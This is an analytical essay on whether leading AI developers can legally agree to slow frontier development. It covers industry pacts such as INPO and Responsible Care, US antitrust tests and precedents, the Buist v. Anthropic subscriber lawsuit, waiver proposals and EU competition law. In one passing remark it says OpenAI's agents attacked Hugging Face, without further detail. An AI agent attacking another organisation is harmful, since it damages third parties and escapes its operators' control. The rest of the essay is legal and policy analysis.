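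Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar result in 2013 with data up to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study they found that membership cut accidents by roughly two-thirds, possibly because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If AI developers behave similarly, a voluntary pact might do a lot to prevent embarrassing break-ins but much less to slow the race between them.

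The American nuclear industry did better. Operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects and grades every plant roughly every two years. At a private meeting, chief executives learn in front of their peers how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. In the early 1980s a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 the typical figure was zero, according to INPO's head at the time.

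INPO can't be given all the credit, because the government tightened its own rules after the accident and there was no comparable group of reactors outside INPO. It also had the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. Askell and colleagues suggest that the Commission's ability to monitor and punish operators may explain why INPO succeeded where Responsible Care struggled.

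AI developers share one of INPO's advantages, because a serious accident at one company could bring regulation on all of them, just as another meltdown could have closed every reactor in the country. But most nuclear operators in 1979 were local monopolies that lost no customers by helping each other, while Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers.

Leading AI developers already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum and philanthropic donors set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. The Forum has also published guidance on testing models for dangerous capabilities, and in 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

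This work is useful, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) recommends this kind of work, favouring joint testing, shared information and pooled resources. But the work is small in scale, given that Anthropic alone takes in $10 million of revenue in under an hour and a half at its third-quarter rate. Three years after the Forum began, employees of its member companies wrote that the world still lacked the tools to pace frontier AI development.

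### Companies outside the agreement

A pact between the leading companies does not bind the others. If the leaders are four months ahead and cut their speed by half, followers who continue at full speed will catch up in eight months. If the leaders slow by only a quarter, it will take sixteen. Catching up could take longer in practice, because followers that copy the leaders' methods would also slow down somewhat. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers particularly fear losing the lead to Chinese developers of open-weight models.

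Anthropic seems willing to let smaller competitors catch up. According to a post written on its behalf and archived by the newsletter The Code, its preferred form of pacing would restrain only the best models, which would hurt the leading companies' business. If so, the pact would do little to shut out challengers. But it would also guarantee that outsiders eventually reached the frontier, and each one would then have to join or the pact would probably collapse. The pact would have to let newcomers join on the same terms as the founders, and the founders would need to decide in advance what to do about any that refused.

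Hammond would settle the American problem first and leave China for later. That could work for several months but not indefinitely, because Chinese companies could also catch up.

### Who gave them the right

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. He adds in his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

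Other companies object too. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, asked whether a few dominant Silicon Valley companies should define the rules for the world. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent evaluators but said a handful of entities must not control AI's future. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked, said a few laboratories working in private would not solve safety. All three have commercial reasons to want a say, but their objections may still be valid.

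Amodei could correctly reply that each company already sets its own pace and that nobody voted for that either. But a company that disagrees with its rivals can now act differently, and an agreement would remove that option, so a mistake in it would bind all of them.

Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. People who are ill today might reasonably accept more risk than Amodei would, while others would accept none. Five chief executives have no particular authority to choose between these preferences. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, thinks democratic processes should decide the pace, and wants companies to begin by telling the public more about their training and internal use of AI.

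### When a safety pact becomes a cartel

Gomez called the proposed coordination "a cartel by any other name". Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies have asked whether an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies' public support for a slowdown is an illegal agreement (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

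The economic worry is sound whatever the courts decide. If every leading developer postpones its next model by three months, each can keep selling its current one without a better rival to undercut it. Customers pay more or get less, and the companies save on chips. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is also a failure to cooperate, but one that benefits the public.

The terms of a pact would show whether it was mainly about safety. Musk's version, in which companies hold back products but continue their research, would give them most of the commercial benefit of a cartel and do little about recursive self-improvement. A pact that limited the use of new models inside the laboratory, but let companies sell any model that had passed its tests, would do more for safety and less for profits. Agreements to share incident reports or test methods carry even less risk of collusion, because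 they needn't delay any product. Companies have no safety reason to discuss prices or divide up customers.

### A bridge until there is a law

Many supporters of cooperation want it only as a stopgap. Bores and colleagues write that their framework would not replace action by states, Congress or other countries. thezvi prefers a treaty to a federal law, and a federal law to an industry agreement, but notes that the better options may take years. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, reject the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as "a ruse", but also propose a structure for safety talks until the federal government takes the lead.

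Hammond's version is the most detailed. He would let the companies form a consortium with narrow exemptions from antitrust law. It would share safety and security practices, pay for an independent organisation to test models, collect incident reports, monitor how companies use models internally, and enforce a procedure for coordinated delays. The consortium would have some of what INPO had and Responsible Care lacked, but no regulator would back its enforcement of its own rules.

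A temporary pact could easily become permanent. Its members could tell Congress that the problem was under control, just as voluntary safeguards can persuade campaigners to give up on a strict law. An expiry date might prevent this, but it would also give companies a reason to cheat. In the last period before the pact expires, a company that cheats has no later cooperation to lose. Each company can foresee this and so has a reason to cheat one period earlier, and the same reasoning applies to the period before that.

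It would be better to end the pact when a law covering the same risks takes effect. Nobody knows that date in advance, so the companies would still have a reason to keep to the pact, since breaking it could end their future cooperation. Once the law took effect, its penalties would replace that threat. Until then, the companies could publish the pact's full text and let a government agency attend their meetings and end the pact if they misused it.

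## What competition law allows

An agreement between AI developers to slow down could break competition law even if every company joined out of fear rather than for profit. In the United States, the main obstacle is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Prosecutors can treat serious violations as crimes, with prison terms of up to ten years. Customers can sue for three times what they lost, and each company in a conspiracy is liable for the whole sum. If an illegal delay made a subscription worth $2 a month less to 10 million customers for three months, they would lose $60 million, and any one of the companies could owe them $180 million.

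### Two tests for agreements between competitors

Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts apply Section 1 only to unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, including agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or restrict output. A judge who puts an agreement in this category doesn't ask why the companies made it or whether it did any harm.

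Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which the Supreme Court set out as a series of steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018):

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality.
2. The companies show that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible.
3. The plaintiff shows that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition.

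Which test a court applies often decides the case. Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers University, found that between 1999 and 2009 American courts threw out 97% of rule-of-reason cases at the first step.

### Why a slowdown may count as restricting output

Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that competitors who agree to pause are promising each other not to build or sell new products. A court could therefore treat the pause as a restriction of output and hold it illegal per se. The companies could reply that they would still sell as much of their current models as customers wanted.

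That reply may not help them, because the Justice Department has challenged an agreement to slow innovation before. In 1969 it sued the largest American carmakers over a joint programme on exhaust pollution that had looked like public-spirited cooperation, alleging that they had used it to delay equipment that would reduce the pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided which test applied.

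Even under the rule of reason, safety is a difficult defence because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, so competitors can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The Court didn't decide whether the society was right about buildings, and it refused to make an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services.

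Developers would have a better defence if their agreement helped customers choose. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, so a shared test that gave them reliable information could improve competition. But the main purpose of pacing is to protect people who aren't the companies' customers, and benefits to them count for little under the rule of reason. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. That is possible, but a company's lawyers would be unwise to rely on it.

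### Which cooperation carries the least risk

The table ranks five kinds of cooperation, starting with the safest under Section 1.

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Reason | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently chosen delays | Very low | The companies have agreed on nothing | Private assurances that a rival will delay too |
| Sharing safety research | Low | It spreads knowledge without limiting what anyone sells | Exchanging release dates, prices or training plans |
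| Common testing standards | Low to moderate | They help buyers compare models, but can shut out competitors | Tests designed to suit the founders' products |
| Agreed capability checkpoints | High | A failed test stops a company from developing or selling a model | Automatic pauses for companies whose own models passed |
| Joint limits on training compute | Very high | They restrict every member's development, even of safe models | Dividing the permitted compute among the members |

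Checkpoints are somewhat easier to defend than compute limits because they respond to a demonstrated danger, and a company can go ahead once it has fixed the problem. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test pauses work and notifies the other developers, who then pause work on similar models. If each company decided for itself whether to pause, the legal risk would be small, but a formal agreement to pause could be illegal per se.

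In another version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

A pact needs clear promises, inspections and penalties to work, and all of these would help a plaintiff prove that the pact existed. A vague pact would be safer in court but less likely to slow anyone down. David Sacks's suggestion that Anthropic and OpenAI agree not to build superintelligence, without any change to antitrust law, would be among the riskiest options.

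### Asking the government together

Companies have far more freedom when they jointly ask the government to restrain them. Under the Supreme Court's Noerr-Pennington doctrine, the Sherman Act generally doesn't apply to competitors who petition the government together, even if they are seeking an advantage.

In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railways had campaigned for laws that would hurt trucking companies and had disguised some of their publicity as the work of independent groups. The US Supreme Court found no violation of antitrust law, even though the railways wanted to damage their competitors.

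*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) was about raising rivals' costs. A small coal company complained that large ones and the miners' union had persuaded the Labor Secretary to set a higher minimum wage for firms selling coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer. Small mines would struggle to pay it. The Supreme Court held that joint efforts to influence officials are legal even when the aim is to eliminate competition.

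Frontier developers could therefore lobby together for a licensing law that they knew would ruin smaller companies. Even if that is regulatory capture, the Sherman Act offers no remedy, so critics would have to defeat the proposal politically.

The protection doesn't cover a sham, such as filing baseless objections just to delay a competitor's permit. It also may not cover efforts to influence a private body. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit had recruited 230 people to join a private fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. Many governments routinely adopted the code as law, but the Court still refused to protect the companies. Developers that packed the board of an industry-run AI standards body could also be denied protection.

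Competitors can't use an illegal agreement to pressure the government either. In 1983 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, DC, jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that they were free to lobby together but that the boycott was illegal per se. Similarly, AI developers can jointly ask Congress for a compulsory wait between models, but they would take a serious legal risk by agreeing to withhold their models until Congress required one.

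### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026 four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in the federal court for Northern California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the four pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes the subscriptions less valuable. They seek triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

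The complaint treats Amodei's September essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. According to Stan, it describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" and cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to July's open letter. They don't dispute that AI is dangerous, but they argue, much as the Supreme Court reasoned about the engineers, that competitors may not decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous.

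They also use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. The inference is weak because a careful company may ask for legal certainty about something already legal. The request is also the sort of petition that the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects, though *Pennington* lets judges admit lobbying as evidence of a company's purpose in some cases.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving an agreement. Section 1 doesn't prohibit parallel conduct, in which companies independently do the same thing. If Anthropic delays a model because its tests look worrying, and OpenAI then decides it can delay too without falling behind, they have not necessarily agreed on anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege facts that suggest an agreement, and that parallel conduct alone is not enough.

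The best precedent for the plaintiffs is probably *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A cinema chain had sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming them all and asking for restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors went along, each knowing that the others had received the request. The Court held that companies can form a conspiracy by accepting an invitation to join a common plan, without negotiating with each other. Amodei's essay was also an invitation that every competitor could see. But the cinema chain had asked for specific terms, while the AI executives mostly endorsed a general idea. Anthropic also released a new model ten days after the essay, which makes it harder to show that the companies had agreed to slow their releases.

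Recent cases on pricing software show how much a price-fixing claim can depend on private information. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), a federal appeals court in July revived a claim that Atlantic City casino-hotels had fixed prices through shared software. The court relied partly on allegations that the hotels knowingly gave the software non-public data and largely followed its recommendations. A different appeals court, whose rulings bind the judge in the AI case, rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels in 2025, though those plaintiffs made somewhat different arguments.

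OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, has confirmed that the company held several weeks of safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If the lawsuit reaches discovery, the plaintiffs could demand records of those talks, which would be much better evidence than essays and posts. The records might also help outsiders judge the companies' motives, as the tobacco industry's documents did.

The subscribers would still have to prove they lost something. Legal 500 reports that a federal judge recently dismissed consumers' claim that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed. AI subscribers would similarly need to show which better model they would have had, and when.

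SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton reported that the judge had refused to let it separate (2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling didn't decide whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

### The dispute over a waiver

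In his essay, Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which would let companies talk without the government present. This was more than Anthropic had requested in 2024, when, according to Felstead, it wanted guidance on what existing law allowed. Holland & Knight also quotes a footnote in which Amodei mentions waivers as a way to support coordination that would affect pacing. A waiver that covered only conversations would not legalize an agreement resulting from them.

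Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption or legislation to start work on safety. Lehane also saw no need for a waiver for OpenAI's talks with its rivals. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, those talks appeared to concern safety cooperation, not a broader agreement to slow development. Altman and Amodei could both be right, because sharing test methods is probably already legal, while jointly limiting training compute probably isn't.

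Two senators, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff, proposed a much smaller exemption that would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies asked Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. If that is right, some companies want more than a narrow exemption.

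Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made the most direct objection. He said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption at once, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic, but the combination he described is dangerous because regulation could keep new competitors out while the exemption lets existing companies stop competing. The danger is smaller if the regulation spares small firms and the exemption covers only threat reports.

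Former Biden administration officials were also sceptical. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. This is a good reason not to exempt threat sharing, but it doesn't show that companies could legally agree to slow down. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern.

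In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views on how the law should treat a coordinated slowdown. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another objected to letting agencies weigh safety against lost competition at all, arguing that the engineers' case may forbid it. At least one was open to an exemption. The Chamber did not name the experts or say how many answered, so the majority view is weak evidence of what antitrust experts in general think.

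### Alternatives to a waiver

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The available tools differ mainly in whom they protect a company from and whether they could cover a slowdown.

| Tool | Protection it gives | Could it cover a joint slowdown? | Main check on a cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
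| Statutory exemption | Can block lawsuits by anyone | Yes, if Congress chooses | Whatever conditions Congress includes |
| Agency guidance | Shows what federal enforcers are likely to accept | It could explain the risk but not remove it | States and customers can still sue |
| Business review letter | States whether the Justice Department intends to challenge a particular plan | In principle | The plan becomes public, and others can still sue |
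| Research-venture law | Guarantees the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses | Probably not | The law excludes many restrictions on members' sales and other research |
| Government-mediated talks | None without a statute behind them | Possibly | Officials can attend and keep records |

A statutory exemption gives companies the most certainty, but it can last long after the reason for it has gone. Congress largely exempted insurance from federal antitrust law in 1945 and did not end most of that protection for health insurers until 2021.

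Guidance is easier to change. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq considers that statement a useful model for reporting AI vulnerabilities, but not for agreements about release dates or the pace of development. The agencies' general guidelines on collaboration would have been another starting point, but the agencies withdrew them in late 2024 without a replacement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked for any new version to cover AI safety. ICLE, another think tank, recommends a safe harbour for research collaborations with up to 25% of the market. Together, the leading AI developers would almost certainly exceed that share, so the safe harbour would help their smaller competitors more.

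A company can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. This can take months, but during the Covid-19 pandemic the agencies promised to answer urgent health and safety requests within seven days. The letter doesn't stop a state or a customer from suing, which is a serious limitation when customers have already sued.

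The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research more firmly. Courts must judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, and members that notify the government in time pay only actual damages if they lose. These protections suit a joint laboratory for alignment research. But the act doesn't generally protect promises to stay out of other research, so it would be of little use for pacing.

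Government-mediated talks need legal authority, because an official's approval doesn't make an agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known about their price-fixing and tacitly approved it. The Defense Production Act provides such authority by allowing competitors to make voluntary agreements for national defence under government supervision, and it gives them a legal defence if someone sues. The attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would work, officials must keep a full transcript of the meetings, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. It is uncertain whether slowing AI research would qualify as national defence.

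Of these options, a badly drafted exemption would leave the most room for a cartel. Research-venture law and business review letters leave the least, but mainly because they would do little to protect a slowdown. If companies do need to slow down together, supervised talks like those under the Defense Production Act are probably the best option, because officials would see any agreement and could end it.

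Felstead would instead prefer Congress to require developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds. Companies that stopped would be obeying a law, not conspiring, and legislators would set the terms. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine would still protect the companies if they lobbied together over those terms.

### The European Union

EU competition law addresses the problem more explicitly. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit or control "technical development". Regulators don't need to prove a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains, in connection with pricing algorithms, that a concerted practice or an exchange of information can be enough. Companies that exchanged their future training plans could therefore be breaking the law even if they never promised each other anything.

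In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. Unlike the carmakers, who held back a technology that would have reduced harm, AI developers would be holding back one they consider dangerous, but they would still be agreeing to limit technical development.

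The EU has no exact equivalent of the American per se rule. In theory, the companies can defend any agreement by showing that it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. The EU's courts have also accepted some professional rules that restrict competition for a legitimate public purpose, so a safety justification has a better chance there than under the engineers' case. But in 2023 the EU's highest court ruled out this public-purpose defence for agreements whose object is to restrict competition, and a joint limit on training compute might well be one.

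The maximum fine under EU competition law is 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, compared with 3% for general-purpose models under the AI Act. An American waiver would not protect a company from an EU fine, so a pact that affected European customers would also need to satisfy the European Commission.
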